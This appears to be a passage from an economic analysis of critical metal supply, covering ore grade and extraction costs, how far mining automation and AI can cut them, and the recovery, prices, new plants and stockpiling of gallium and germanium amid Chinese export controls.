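Economists have also answered Skinner by modelling supply. *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth* (Stuermer and Schwerhoff, 2019) models mining firms that invest in new extraction technology when demand rises. This turns poorer deposits into reserves, so extraction can grow indefinitely. But the model assumes that the quantity of metal rises smoothly as grade falls, which excludes the barrier Skinner described.

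The record so far supports the economists. According to a University of Geneva study quoted in Reason's *Physical Scientists Are So Darned Cute When They Finally Understand Economics*, technology and larger operations have let miners work poorer ore for 150 years while the real price of most metals fell. Skinner would reply that miners had not yet reached the barrier. In any case, the world is unlikely to mine a metal to the last deposit. A paper from IIED, the International Institute for Environment and Development, describes a growing consensus that rising costs would end demand long before then.

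Some ores avoid the barrier. Skinner mentions deep-sea nodules with up to 1.5% copper. The copper is scattered through manganese oxides rather than forming its own mineral, but the grade is high enough to make up for this. Geologists have also found unexpected kinds of deposit, such as the carbonatite rocks that became the main source of niobium after the Second World War. Skinner thought further surprises were more likely for elements with distinctive chemistry, such as tin and tungsten, than for copper or zinc.

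Gallium and dysprosium are the most useful exceptions here, because the world already gets both from material containing well under 0.1% of the metal. An alumina refinery dissolves bauxite anyway, and the gallium dissolves with the aluminium. In the southern Chinese clays, weathering has already freed the rare earths from their original minerals, so a salt solution can wash them out. Neither metal's extraction cost therefore includes breaking down the rock. A cheap low-grade source usually has some such advantage, and whether another country has a source with a similar advantage matters more than the grade alone.

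### The cost per kilogram

The cost of producing a kilogram of metal is roughly:

**cost = h ÷ (g × r) + separation + refining + waste + capital − by-product credits**

Here h is the cost of mining, moving and grinding a tonne of rock, g is the grade in kilograms of metal per tonne, and r is the share of the metal that the plant recovers. By-product credits are the income from selling anything else recovered from the rock.

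Only the first term depends directly on grade. If the grade falls to a tenth, the miner has to handle ten times as much rock to get the same amount of metal.

Suppose a plant extracted neodymium from ordinary rock, which contains 40 ppm, or 0.04 kg per tonne. If the plant recovered half, each tonne would yield 0.02 kg, so a kilogram would take 50 tonnes of rock. At $20 a tonne, handling alone would cost $1,000 per kilogram of neodymium. If automation cut handling costs by 90%, handling would still cost $100 per kilogram.

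Electricity use limits such cuts. Grinding rock finely takes about 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so grinding the 50 tonnes needed for a kilogram of neodymium takes about 1,000 kilowatt-hours. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $50, however few people work at the mine. This is half of the cost per kilogram that remains after the 90% cut.

Neodymium oxide sold for about $73 a kilogram in 2025. The oxide is 86% neodymium by weight, so this is about $85 per kilogram of contained neodymium. Even the automated mine would therefore lose money, before counting the cost of separation.

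However, the price changes a lot. Neodymium oxide averaged $134 in 2022 and $56 in 2024, according to USGS (2025). *Rare earths surge above price floor given to MP Materials* (2026) reports that the mixed oxide of neodymium and praseodymium that magnet makers buy reached $123 in early 2026, up from $63 the previous July. At that price, a producer could cover the $100 of handling and have about $40 left for everything else. But an analyst at Benchmark Mineral Intelligence expected prices to start falling by the end of March, and companies don't build mines on the basis of one quarter's high prices.

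By-products would help more than the price would. The same rock has about 9 ppm of praseodymium, 5 of dysprosium and 1 of terbium, the other rare earths used in magnets. USGS (2026) gives 2025 prices of $239 a kilogram for dysprosium oxide and $1,010 for terbium oxide. If the plant recovers half of each metal, and praseodymium sells for as much as neodymium, a tonne of ordinary rock yields about $3.50 worth of magnet metals, only about half of it from neodymium. If handling costs $2 a tonne, that leaves roughly $1.50 a tonne for all the chemistry.

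That isn't nearly enough if the plant has to break down the rock itself. The clay estimate that Skinner used is about 16 gigajoules per tonne of mineral treated. With natural gas at $3 a gigajoule, the heat alone would cost $48 a tonne. Some of the neodymium in ordinary rock is in small grains of rare-earth minerals, which a plant might separate before treating them, so the true cost could be far lower. But it would have to be more than 95% lower for the neodymium to cover it. The cost of chemical processing therefore rules out a profit from ordinary rock, even if automation makes the digging almost free.

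In a real ore the proportions are reversed. At 7,000 ppm neodymium and 60% recovery, handling ore at $20 a tonne costs less than $5 per kilogram of neodymium recovered. Driverless trucks can save only part of that, so whether such a mine can compete depends on separation and refining.

Automated handling matters most between these extremes. Suppose a producer can spend half of the $85 on handling. If handling costs $20 a tonne and recovery is 50%, the rock must contain at least 940 ppm of neodymium. At $2 a tonne, 94 ppm is enough. Tailings, ash and poor deposits between those two grades would become worth assessing, as long as their neodymium was in a form that a plant could extract cheaply.

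Miners move an average of 3 million tonnes of rock for each tonne of gold, according to Mining Engineering's *Annual Review 2021* (2022), which covers 777 operations producing 79% of the world's gold. The neodymium example requires 50,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Gold is worth mining at such low concentrations because it sells for thousands of times more than copper and usually occurs as metal, which a weak cyanide solution can dissolve without attacking the rest of the rock. Even gold would become very expensive if its deposits ran out. *Producing metals from common rock* (Palacios, Abadias Llamas and colleagues, 2019) models gold extraction from average crust and describes an energy requirement that rises towards infinity as the grade approaches zero.

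Some low-grade sources need no new mining. USGS's *Critical Minerals in Subduction-related Magmatic-Hydrothermal Systems of the United States* reports that producers have routinely discarded most of the critical by-products in the western states' copper-type ores, except rhenium and tellurium. Copper sales already pay for mining and grinding that rock, so the first term of the formula is almost zero. But the United States has too little refining capacity, and unless it adds more, it may have to export the by-products in copper concentrate and buy them back.

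### What automation can cut

The most obvious saving from automation is wages. A remote mine can also spend less on flights and camps for workers, and driverless trucks don't have to stop for shift changes. The same trucks and drills can then work more hours, which spreads their cost over more rock. Better prediction of breakdowns has the same effect. AI can also reduce spending on exploration, by choosing better places to drill, and on engineering, by producing and checking designs faster. If robots become good at construction, the cost of building the plant falls too.

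A well-run plant wastes less energy, acid, explosives, tyres and grinding steel, but each tonne of rock still needs some. Automation makes these inputs much cheaper only if it also spreads to the power stations, chemical works and steel mills that supply them. The cost of waste disposal depends partly on volume, since a mine that handles 50 tonnes of rock for a kilogram of metal has to put nearly all of that rock somewhere. Permits take time more than money, and a mining company can't replace the people who decide on them, because they aren't its employees.

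This limits how far automating the mine can cut costs on its own. Suppose the $20 a tonne in the neodymium example consists of $6 for wages, $9 for energy and supplies, and $5 for equipment. Eliminating wages and halving the cost of equipment would still leave $11.50 a tonne, or $575 per kilogram of neodymium. Reaching the $2 a tonne assumed above would also require energy and supplies to become several times cheaper.

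Actual savings so far are smaller still. The best-known figures come from Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The company estimated that in 2016 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per tonne. If loading and hauling were half of the $20, a 15% saving would bring the neodymium example from $1,000 down to $925.

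Adoption has gone much further since then. By early 2025, about 80% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks in the Pilbara were automated, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (Madlangbayan and Thorne, 2025). The company also ran about 200 trains with its own driverless system, and its Gudai-Darri mine had autonomous drills and water carts and an automated laboratory. At BHP's iron ore operations in Western Australia, more than 30% of trucks were automated by 2022. A company does not convert most of its fleet to a technology that loses money, but we can't infer the size of the savings from adoption alone. Iron ore is also unusually well suited to automation because the mines are huge, the trucks repeat the same routes, and the ore needs little chemical processing.

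The gains in processing are also modest. Freeport-McMoRan, an American copper company, reported that its Bagdad mill in Arizona handled about 10% more ore a day after engineers began using an AI model to choose the settings, and that recovery rose by one percentage point. In the neodymium example, a one-point rise in recovery, from 50% to 51%, would save about $20 per kilogram. BHP and Microsoft began a similar project in 2023 at Escondida in Chile, where software recommends settings and operators decide whether to use them.

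The evidence on AI in exploration consists mostly of individual finds. BHP has used AI to discover copper deposits in Australia and the United States, and the Australian firms Earth AI and Legacy Minerals announced a palladium discovery in November 2024. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to look for ore, raised $537 million to develop projects such as the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, so investors evidently think the method works. But Madlangbayan and Thorne don't report how many holes each company drilled to make its finds, so there is no success rate to compare with that of ordinary prospecting.

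Better exploration would also do little for gallium, since known bauxite already holds far more of it than the world uses.

Distrust of AI and the cost of investment have slowed adoption. Keith Flynn, formerly of the industrial software company AspenTech, told Madlangbayan and Thorne that miners hesitate to depend fully on AI models and prefer systems that keep a person in the loop. He ranked capital investment as the next obstacle, particularly at remote sites with unreliable power and connections. Large producers such as Rio Tinto can absorb these costs more easily than small producers of minor metals, such as a company planning to produce a few dozen tonnes of germanium a year.

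### How long a mine takes

A new mine takes roughly 16 years on average. About twelve of those pass between discovery and the end of the feasibility studies, while the company drills to find out how much ore there is, tests how to process it, designs the mine, applies for permits and looks for investors. Planning and construction take another four or five years.

AI can speed up interpreting drill results and comparing mine designs. An automated laboratory can test more samples at once, and robots may eventually build the plant faster. But automation can't shorten an environmental survey that has to cover several seasons. Public consultation and lawsuits also take time, and governments can shorten them more easily than robots can.

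If permits, consultation and lawsuits account for five of the 16 years and automation halves the rest, the mine still takes ten and a half years. That would help investors a lot: at a 10% annual return, they need to earn back $4.59 for each dollar spent 16 years before production, but only $2.72 for each dollar spent ten and a half years before. But a country facing a cut-off would still have to wait far longer than any stockpile of gallium or dysprosium is likely to last.

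A new plant can take time to reach full output after construction ends. S&P Global (2026) expects announced capacity for neodymium and praseodymium oxide outside China to reach 58,000 tonnes by 2028, but actual production to reach only 27,000. It attributes the gap to difficulties in commissioning (getting a new plant to run as designed) and a shortage of feedstock. That would leave production about 25,000 tonnes short of demand outside China. AI control might help with commissioning, since operators spend much of that period looking for settings that work, but it can't supply the mined concentrate that separation plants need.

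### If robots build the mines

The estimates so far assume that automation improves an otherwise ordinary mining industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider a much larger change, in which robots build the factories that make more robots. They call it a rough research note and acknowledge that its numbers are uncertain.

They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Physical output might rise about tenfold if AI brought ordinary workers and firms up to the level of the best, and people who had lost office jobs moved into manual work. Robots would then take over the manual work too, and industrial growth would depend on how quickly robots and their factories could build more robots and factories.

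Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturers' annual value added is about half the value of their plant and equipment, so if they spent all of it on more plant and equipment, the stock would double in roughly two years. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, though including the cost of new factories makes this considerably longer. After adjusting both estimates, they settle on a doubling time of about a year, which would shorten as the technology improved. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

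They guess that a lack of resources will not cap this growth. Efficiency, substitution and better mining have always got around shortages, they argue, and economists have learned to distrust predictions that this will stop. They add that the human body is a working machine made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so the eventual limit should be energy rather than materials. They accept that resources could still be a bottleneck before then.

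A rough calculation suggests when neodymium might become a bottleneck for humanoid robots. It starts from an estimate that fewer than 100,000 have been built so far. If the total doubled every year, there would be about 51 million robots after nine doublings. If each robot needed 1 kg of neodymium for its motors, the robots built the following year would need 51,000 tonnes. That is nearly all the neodymium mined today, if neodymium is about a sixth of the world's rare earth output. From then on, supply would have to double every year to keep up.

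Past shortages are a poor guide to what would happen then, because mining has never had to grow that fast. If new mines took even five years to open, the mines companies started each year would have to meet demand 32 times that year's level. Robot makers would probably switch to motors without neodymium before demand grew that much, and accept heavier or less efficient machines. This would support the guess that resources do not cap growth, though substitution would contribute more than mining.

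Davidson and Hadshar calculate that, at the far end of their scenario, sunlight could power about 100 trillion robots. If each robot contained 1 kg of neodymium, together they would contain 100 billion tonnes. By Skinner's proportions, all the ore minerals in the continental crust hold between about 9 and 90 billion tonnes of neodymium. Building that many robots would therefore require crossing the mineralogical barrier or doing without the metal.

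Enough energy would make it possible to cross the barrier. By Skinner's figures, producing copper from common rock at today's rate of about 23 million tonnes a year would take about twice the world's current total energy use. If energy use grew a thousandfold, which Davidson and Hadshar think there is room for, the same amount of copper would take about 0.2% of it. Goeller and Weinberg made much the same assumption about abundant energy fifty years earlier.

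None of this settles whether a chokepoint would survive. Davidson and Hadshar's guess concerns growth in the world as a whole, and world output can grow quickly while one country denies a metal to another. In their scenario, being denied a metal may do more damage for a time. If two rivals are both doubling their robots every year and one loses a year to a shortage of magnets, it will have half as many robots as the other.

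### Why relative cost matters

China can automate too. It already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, and its refineries have years of operating data for training control systems. If automation halves everyone's costs, a foreign plant becomes cheaper to run, but its costs still exceed a Chinese plant's by the same percentage.

Automation's effect on competition depends on which cost it reduces. Suppose a Chinese producer with rich ore spends $5 per kilogram on handling and $55 on processing, while a foreign producer with poor ore spends $50 and $55. The foreign metal costs $45 more. If both producers cut handling costs by 90%, the difference shrinks to $4.50, but if both halve their processing costs instead, it stays at $45. Driverless trucks can therefore narrow the cost gap between poor and rich ores, while better chemistry narrows it only if the foreign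 producer has it and China doesn't. Reducing the labour needed also favours countries where wages are high, such as Australia and the United States.

The Chinese producer can also sell its metal at a loss for long enough to close a foreign plant, or the government can lift its restrictions, as Nath and Bean warned would-be graphite producers. Cheaper automation doesn't protect a private company against either.

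Absolute cost still matters to a government that wants supply in an emergency. If gallium from a plant at home or in an allied country cost $200 a kilogram more than Chinese gallium, buying all 19,000 kg of a year's US consumption there would cost an extra $3.8 million. That is a small sum for a defence ministry, but a manufacturer whose rivals buy Chinese gallium has little reason to pay its share. For metals used in such small amounts, a government could afford to keep an uncompetitive plant open even without automation. A cheaper process would save much more public money for neodymium, because the world uses tens of thousands of tonnes of it a year.

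## Gallium and germanium, recovered from aluminium, zinc and coal

China is the leading supplier of gallium and germanium because its companies fitted recovery equipment to refineries, smelters and coal plants, while most foreign companies did not. A new producer therefore needs an existing plant to attach the equipment to, rather than a mine. It also needs customers who will keep buying from it if Chinese prices fall.

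### Gallium from bauxite

Alumina refineries grind bauxite and heat it under pressure with caustic soda. The aluminium minerals dissolve, and most of the iron stays behind as red mud. As the liquid cools, hydrated alumina crystallises out. The refinery reheats the remaining liquid, called Bayer liquor, and uses it on the next batch of ore.

Much of the gallium dissolves along with the aluminium. There is too little of it to crystallise readily, so most stays in the liquor, where its concentration rises with each cycle until the alumina crystals carry away as much gallium as new ore brings in. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026) puts typical liquor at 30–80 ppm of gallium and the threshold for profitable recovery at about 80–100 ppm. Refineries that have run for a long time or use gallium-rich ore can reach 200–300 ppm.

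A recovery plant captures the gallium by ion exchange, diverting some of the liquor through columns of resin beads. The beads bind gallium and let most of the aluminium pass, a difficult separation because the liquor contains so much more aluminium. The plant returns the liquor to the refinery, washes the gallium off the beads and passes an electric current through the resulting solution. Gallium melts at 29.8°C, so the metal collects at the negative electrode as a liquid. This primary gallium is usually about 99.99% pure.

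Semiconductor makers need metal that is at least 99.9999% pure. Refiners wash the metal with acid and then freeze it slowly, several times. Impurities tend to stay in the remaining liquid, which the refiners pour off.

Purification is much less of a chokepoint than primary production. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* puts China's share of refined gallium at around half, although refiners elsewhere still depend on Chinese feedstock. Purification also adds little to the price. According to the price-reporting agency Argus (2026), Chinese exporters were asking $550–600 a kilogram for 99.99% gallium in May 2026 and $560–625 for 99.9999%.

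A Chinese company, Sunresin, also makes as much as 90% of the world's supply of the resin, and its product holds more gallium and lasts longer than older ones. In January 2025 China added the resin and ion-exchange methods to its list of controlled technologies, and industry sources told CSIS that exports of the best resin had stopped. Other recovery methods exist, including solvents and chemical precipitation, so the restriction raises the cost of producing gallium outside China but doesn't prevent it.

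### Germanium from zinc and coal

Sphalerite, the main ore mineral of zinc, often contains some germanium. The Payne Institute gives a concentration of 50–150 ppm for the ores that matter for germanium supply. When a smelter roasts the ore, germanium collects in the flue dust at 1,000–5,000 ppm, so roasting concentrates it more than tenfold before recovery begins.

Tolcin describes the remaining steps. The plant leaches the residue with acid and precipitates a germanium concentrate from the solution. It then treats the concentrate with chlorine to make germanium tetrachloride, a liquid that boils below 90°C and so is easy to purify by distillation. Makers of optical fibre buy the tetrachloride itself.

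Other customers need the germanium processed further. Adding water turns the tetrachloride into germanium dioxide, which hydrogen reduces to metal. The refiner melts the metal and casts it into bars. To purify a bar by zone refining, the refiner moves a heater along it, melting a narrow band at a time. The impurities stay in the molten band and collect at one end, which the refiner cuts off. The pure metal can then be grown into single crystals for solar cells and lenses.

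The other source of germanium is coal. Most coal contains only a few ppm of germanium, but a few lignite deposits contain hundreds, including Lincang in Yunnan, Wulantuga in Inner Mongolia and Pavlovskoye in the Russian Far East. When the coal burns, the germanium evaporates and then condenses on the fine ash. Refiners leach the ash and make germanium tetrachloride, as they do with germanium from zinc.

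At these deposits the germanium can be worth more than the fuel, which in effect makes it the main product rather than a by-product. At 200 ppm and 70% recovery, a tonne of coal yields 140 grams of germanium, worth about $450 at the Chinese export price in May 2026. Lignite usually sells for a few tens of dollars a tonne.

Germanium production figures are unreliable. Tolcin reports that industry estimates for 2023 ranged from 100 to 200 tonnes worldwide. Two Chinese companies, Yunnan Chihong and Lincang Xinyuan, reported 65.9 and 47.7 tonnes that year, or 113.6 tonnes together. Unless both counted some of the same metal, the world total was probably nearer 200. Estimates of China's share also vary, with Argus putting it at 60–70% of capacity and the Payne Institute at 88% of supply.

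### How much the world could recover

Gallium figures are better. Schnebele estimates that the world had the capacity to make 1,700 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025 but made only about 900, of which about 9 came from Japan and Russia. China had 1,600 tonnes of that capacity, so its plants ran at little more than half capacity.

The world mines roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which contains 22,500 tonnes of gallium at an average concentration of 50 ppm. Producers recover 4% of that gallium, and the other 21,600 tonnes stay in the red mud or leave with the alumina.

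A realistic plant couldn't capture all of this. The Payne Institute assumes that 70% of the gallium dissolves and that a recovery plant gets 30% of that, or 21% overall. On those assumptions, the world's bauxite could supply about 4,700 tonnes of gallium a year, five times current production. This is slightly too high, because some bauxite goes into cement and abrasives instead of to a refinery. Refineries outside China make about 40% of the world's alumina, so their share would be roughly 1,900 tonnes, twice current world gallium production.

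Frenzel, Ketris and colleagues (2016), in *On the current and future availability of gallium*, studied this potential in more detail using availability curves, which show how much of a by-product companies would supply at each price. At first, supply rises easily with price, because more refineries find it worthwhile to install equipment. Once every suitable refinery has done so, the curve turns steeply upwards, and supply can grow only if companies mine more of the main product or start treating material with less gallium in it.

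Frenzel and colleagues found that bauxite and zinc ores could supply at least five times as much gallium as was then being produced, and that coal could add at least another 1.3 times that amount. The main limit was therefore installed capacity. They did not expect the world to use up even this minimum potential before 2050, and predicted that any short-term shortages would have causes other than geology. The shortage that followed China's 2023 controls fits that prediction.

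The German research centre HZDR's *Annual Production of Gallium und Germanium could be much higher* (2016) gives Frenzel's ranges for both metals, each with a 95% probability. In tonnes a year:

| Metal | Output in 2014 | Supply potential | Recent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 440 | 2,900–10,400 | About 900 (2025) |
| Germanium | 165 | 1,200–4,300 | 100–200 (2023) |

These estimates assume the prices and technology of the time, as Frenzel, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2017) state in *Quantifying the relative availability of high-tech by-product metals*. They also assume that companies keep mining bauxite, zinc and coal. Bauxite mining has grown by more than half since 2014, and gallium and germanium both cost more now, so more gallium could probably be recovered today. Gallium output has doubled since 2014 but is still less than a third of the lower estimate.

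Germanium depends much more on one source, coal. *On the geological availability of germanium* (Frenzel, Ketris and Gutzmer, 2014) estimates that proven reserves of zinc ore and coal held at least 119,000 tonnes of recoverable germanium. About 112,000 tonnes of that was in coal containing more than 200 ppm germanium, and only 7,000 was in zinc ores. The zinc ores alone could supply 200 tonnes a year for 35 years. At least 440,000 tonnes more should become recoverable, mostly from coal containing between 8 and 200 ppm. Nobody would mine such coal for its germanium, so much of this future supply would disappear if countries stopped burning coal.

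### Why the foreign plants closed

China's gallium industry grew because the government required aluminium producers to install recovery equipment. Its output of primary gallium rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. Kazakhstan stopped primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, attributes these closures to the oversupply and unstable prices that resulted from China's expansion.

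Demand from makers of LED lamps, which use gallium compounds, probably made the glut worse. China was also subsidising these companies, and Funaiole and colleagues report that they put $16.7 billion into wafers and chips in 2009 and 2010. By 2014 China was cutting back because the LED industry had also built too much.

Bauxite deposits had little to do with China's position in gallium production. China has its own bauxite but increasingly imports it, and Guinea supplied 56% of those imports in 2022. If Guinea or Australia refined more of its bauxite at home, with equipment to recover gallium, gallium production would move there too.

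The same risks discourage new producers now. An alumina refinery earns little from gallium at normal prices. On the Payne Institute's assumptions, a tonne of alumina comes with 26 grams of recoverable gallium, worth about $8 at $300 a kilogram, while the alumina itself sells for several hundred dollars. To earn an extra 2% or 3% in revenue, the owner has to run an additional chemical process on the liquor that the whole refinery depends on.

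China's idle plants are a bigger deterrent. They could produce another 700 tonnes a year, several times as much as all the foreign projects under construction. CSIS warns that China could flood the market as soon as competitors began to expand. China may not need to do so deliberately. A trader quoted by Argus said in May 2026 that Chinese gallium capacity was still growing, and China's solar industry has been moving away from technologies that use the metal. If the government stopped restricting exports, foreign prices would fall a long way.

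### Prices inside and outside China

European prices for both metals have risen roughly eightfold or more since China introduced export licences. In dollars per kilogram:

| Date | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, before the controls | Under 275 | 1,294 (2022 average) |
| Europe, mid-2025 | 687 (May) | 3,500–3,700 (June) |
| Europe, 12 May 2026 | 2,300–2,500 | 10,300–11,000 |
| Exports from China, 12 May 2026 | 550–600 | 3,225–3,250 |

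The mid-2025 germanium price is from Argus' *European germanium metal prices surge on tight market* (2025), which gives an average of $1,353 for the previous ten years. The gallium price continued to rise after May 2026, and Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports a European price above $3,000 in September.

The price of germanium rose in stages. Chinese exporters charged $1,110–1,210 at the start of 2023 and only $1,450–1,550 at the start of June 2024, well after licensing began. By late September the price was $2,580–2,680, according to Argus' *Ge buyers seek new supply, alternatives as demand rises* (2024), which mentions both the export restrictions and demand from defence and advanced computing. The steepest rise followed the ban on sales to the United States and a campaign against smuggling.

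Chinese buyers have not faced the same shortage. Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* found that germanium prices within China had fallen 23% from their October 2024 peak by August 2025, while European prices were rising. In May 2026, gallium of 99.99% purity cost about $315 a kilogram inside China, roughly $575 for export and $2,400 in Europe. Most of the difference is the premium buyers will pay for metal that has already cleared the licensing system, not a drop in Chinese refiners' efficiency.

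Chinese prices have been rising too, partly because of speculation. In May 2026 an online trading platform launched new contracts for both metals, and gallium rose by the 10% daily limit. A trader told Argus that individual investors dominated the platform. Some Chinese producers then raised their asking prices.

These prices should make gallium recovery very profitable. The Greek company Metlen claims it can produce gallium for under $300 a kilogram and is aiming for $100. If the $300 claim is right, its costs are already close to the Chinese domestic price, despite CSIS's argument that foreign plants can't compete without Chinese resin. But Metlen hasn't begun commercial production, and its figure may not include the cost of building the plant. Even if the true cost were $600, Metlen would earn several times that at the September 2026 price.

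### The new plants

Two gallium plants outside China are under construction, and several other projects are at earlier stages:

| Plant | Planned yearly output | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, Wagerup, Australia | 100 tonnes of gallium | Construction began in August 2026 |
| Metlen, Agios Nikolaos, Greece | 50 tonnes of gallium | Under construction, with production due in 2027 |
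| Rio Tinto, Quebec, Canada | 40 tonnes of gallium | First gallium extracted in a laboratory in May 2025 |
| AOS, Stade, Germany | 40–60 tonnes of gallium | Restart planned by 2027 |
| Korea Zinc, Onsan, South Korea | 10 tonnes of germanium | Trial runs planned for 2027, production for 2028 |
| Atalco, Gramercy, United States | Not announced | $450 million of government finance proposed |
| Nyrstar, Clarksville, United States | Not announced | $150 million plan on hold in 2025 |

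The Australian plant is the largest, and governments are paying for much of it. *Alcoa to build gallium plant at Wagerup refinery* (Venna, 2026) reports that Alcoa and the Australian, Japanese and US governments made the final investment decision in July. The partners had expected to decide by the end of 2025 and start production in 2026, so the project is running late. Its planned output has also grown, from about 55 tonnes a year to the 100 tonnes given in Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa's alumina refinery*. That is up to a tenth of world supply, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia*.

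Metlen has done more to find private customers. A US technology company will take about 25% of its output, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece-based METLEN signs long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. A Japanese chemical company agreed in October 2026 to take up to 16% from the third quarter of 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. That leaves about 30 tonnes a year without an announced buyer.

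Metlen says its 50 tonnes would meet all of Europe's demand, but European companies have been slow to sign. Its chairman, Evangelos Mytilineos, told the Financial Times that these companies would not pay more than they do for Chinese metal, according to Miningmx's *Europe risks missing out on gallium boom* (2026). A manufacturer with a Chinese supplier and a licence may pay far less than the European market price. It also has to consider the risk that the price drops during a ten-year contract. Move the Needle offers a less worrying explanation, that electronics and defence companies take a long time to approve any new material and don't always announce their contracts.

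Metlen's target of 50 tonnes of gallium a year is also ambitious for the size of its refinery. After expansion, the refinery will be able to make 1.265 million tonnes of alumina a year, which would yield about 33 tonnes of gallium on the Payne Institute's assumptions. To reach 50 tonnes, Metlen would need bauxite with more gallium than the institute assumes, or a recovery rate about 1.5 times as high.

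American progress has been slow. The country's only operating alumina refinery, at Gramercy in Louisiana, could yield about 32 tonnes of gallium a year, more than the 19 tonnes US companies report using. Nyrstar proposed recovering gallium and germanium at its zinc smelter in Tennessee. But in November 2023 it suspended the mines that supplied the smelter, because zinc prices had fallen and its costs had risen.

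The Australian and Greek plants would together produce 150 tonnes of gallium a year, compared with the 9 tonnes that plants outside China made in 2025. That would be enough for the reported needs of the United States and Europe, with about 80 tonnes left for Japan and other buyers. No germanium project is comparable. Korea Zinc's 10 tonnes would be 5–10% of world production.

Korea Zinc's plant also shows how much germanium producers depend on high prices. It will cost 140 billion won, or about $100 million, to build. To earn 10% a year over twenty years, the company would need nearly $1,200 per kilogram of germanium just to cover construction. That is almost as much as the average germanium price over the decade to 2025.

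### What a stockpile would cost

A year's supply of gallium for US companies, 19,000 kilograms, would cost about $11 million at the 2025 import price of $580 a kilogram, or $57 million at $3,000 a kilogram. Covering the 22-month gap between losing Chinese gallium and opening a new source would take about 35,000 kilograms, costing $20 million to $105 million.

CSIS recommends a stockpile of at least 50 tonnes, built up over five years. Even at $3,000 a kilogram that would cost $150 million, and Congress has already provided $2 billion for stockpiling critical minerals.

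The difficulty is finding the metal, because 10 tonnes a year is more than all the primary gallium that plants outside China made in 2025. Most of the other supply from outside China comes from recycling, which can't replace primary production for long. Schnebele finds that US recyclers recover no gallium from old products, only from scrap left over from making new ones. CSIS estimates that Japanese refiners get about 40% of their feedstock from scrap and 60% from China. If Chinese supply stopped and scrap continued to return at the same rate, the refiners would have 40% of their usual feedstock after one cycle and 16% after two.

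A large US purchase in 2026 would therefore have pushed up the price for other buyers in allied countries. After the Australian and Greek plants open, a purchase of that size would help keep them in business.

CSIS gives stored gallium a shelf life of one year. Gallium doesn't decay, so the limit presumably applies to its certified purity, and a refiner could purify old stock again. The agency could also sell older metal to manufacturers each year and replace it.

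A more serious problem is that most of the gallium Americans use arrives inside other products. US companies imported 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers in 2025. The compound is 48% gallium by weight, so the wafers contained about 53 tonnes of gallium, nearly three times the reported consumption of gallium metal. CSIS estimates that total US use, including LEDs and magnets, is up to 200 tonnes a year.

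A stockpile of metal helps supply wafers only if a company in a friendly country can make them. Sumitomo Electric and Dowa in Japan and Freiberger in Germany could. AXT, the only wafer manufacturer headquartered in the United States, makes all its wafers in China.

### How much damage a cut-off would do

Two estimates by US Geological Survey researchers of the economic damage from losing gallium supplies differ by a factor of 75. A 2022 analysis, which Funaiole and colleagues cited for CSIS, found that losing 30% of gallium supply could reduce US economic output by $602 billion. A 2024 study that CSIS cited two years later found that a complete Chinese embargo could cost about $8 billion of GDP. The Survey projection that Nath and Bean cite is lower, at $3.4 billion, even though it also covers germanium, so the $8 billion may be towards the top of a range.

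The larger figure makes sense only if manufacturers can't adapt. Suppose every radio chip needs gallium, every phone needs a radio chip, and nobody can switch materials or divert gallium from less important uses. Losing 30% of the gallium would then stop 30% of phone production, even though each phone contains almost none. An estimate of total output can also count the same loss several times, once for the chip, again for the phone and again for the shop that would have sold it. GDP avoids this by counting only the value each business adds. The 2024 study probably also allows for more adjustment.

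Gallium's price makes the $602 billion estimate hard to believe. If the United States uses 200 tonnes of gallium a year, counting everything it imports, a 30% loss is 60 tonnes, and the estimated damage is about $10 million per missing kilogram. The $8 billion estimate works out at $40,000 per kilogram if all 200 tonnes are lost. In September 2026 gallium sold for about $3,000 a kilogram, and a factory that stood to lose millions for lack of a kilogram would have offered much more.

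This comparison isn't conclusive, because the price reflects gallium's value in the least valuable use that still gets it, and supply was never cut off completely. US companies reported using slightly more gallium in 2025 than in 2024, even though the Chinese ban was in force for most of 2025, so the ban didn't test either estimate.

A stockpile looks worthwhile even with the smallest figure, a $3.4 billion loss. If a $57 million reserve prevented a tenth of that loss, it would save about six times its cost, and the government would still own any unused metal.

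### What automation would add for gallium

Aluminium producers already pay for the mining, so automating it would barely reduce the cost of gallium. The remaining costs are the recovery plant, chemicals, electricity and staff.

A recovery plant needs few workers. If the Australian plant employed 50 people at $100,000 a year each, wages would come to $50 per kilogram of gallium. Construction costs more, since a 10% annual return over twenty years on the US government's $174 million stake alone would require about $200 per kilogram. If robots halved the cost of construction and then did all the work of running the plant, they would save about $150 per kilogram.

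AI could help more with the chemistry. A better resin would let refineries whose liquor contains less gallium recover it profitably, and one made outside China would get around the export restriction. Automated laboratories are well suited to finding such a resin because they can test many candidate materials in Bayer liquor, but Chinese companies can run the same search.

At current prices, a new plant would be profitable without any of this. The Australian plant would earn $300 million a year at $3,000 a kilogram and $30 million at $300. Saving $150 per kilogram would add $15 million a year, which is small compared with the uncertainty in its earnings.

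The saving would matter after a price collapse. Gallium cost about $240 a kilogram inside China in January 2026. If foreign prices fell to that level, a plant with costs of $300 a kilogram would lose $60 on each kilogram. The full $150 saving would make it profitable again, provided Chinese producers did not cut their own costs and prices by as much.

A government could achieve the same result by paying the $60. For 100 tonnes a year this would cost $6 million.

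### Guaranteed purchases

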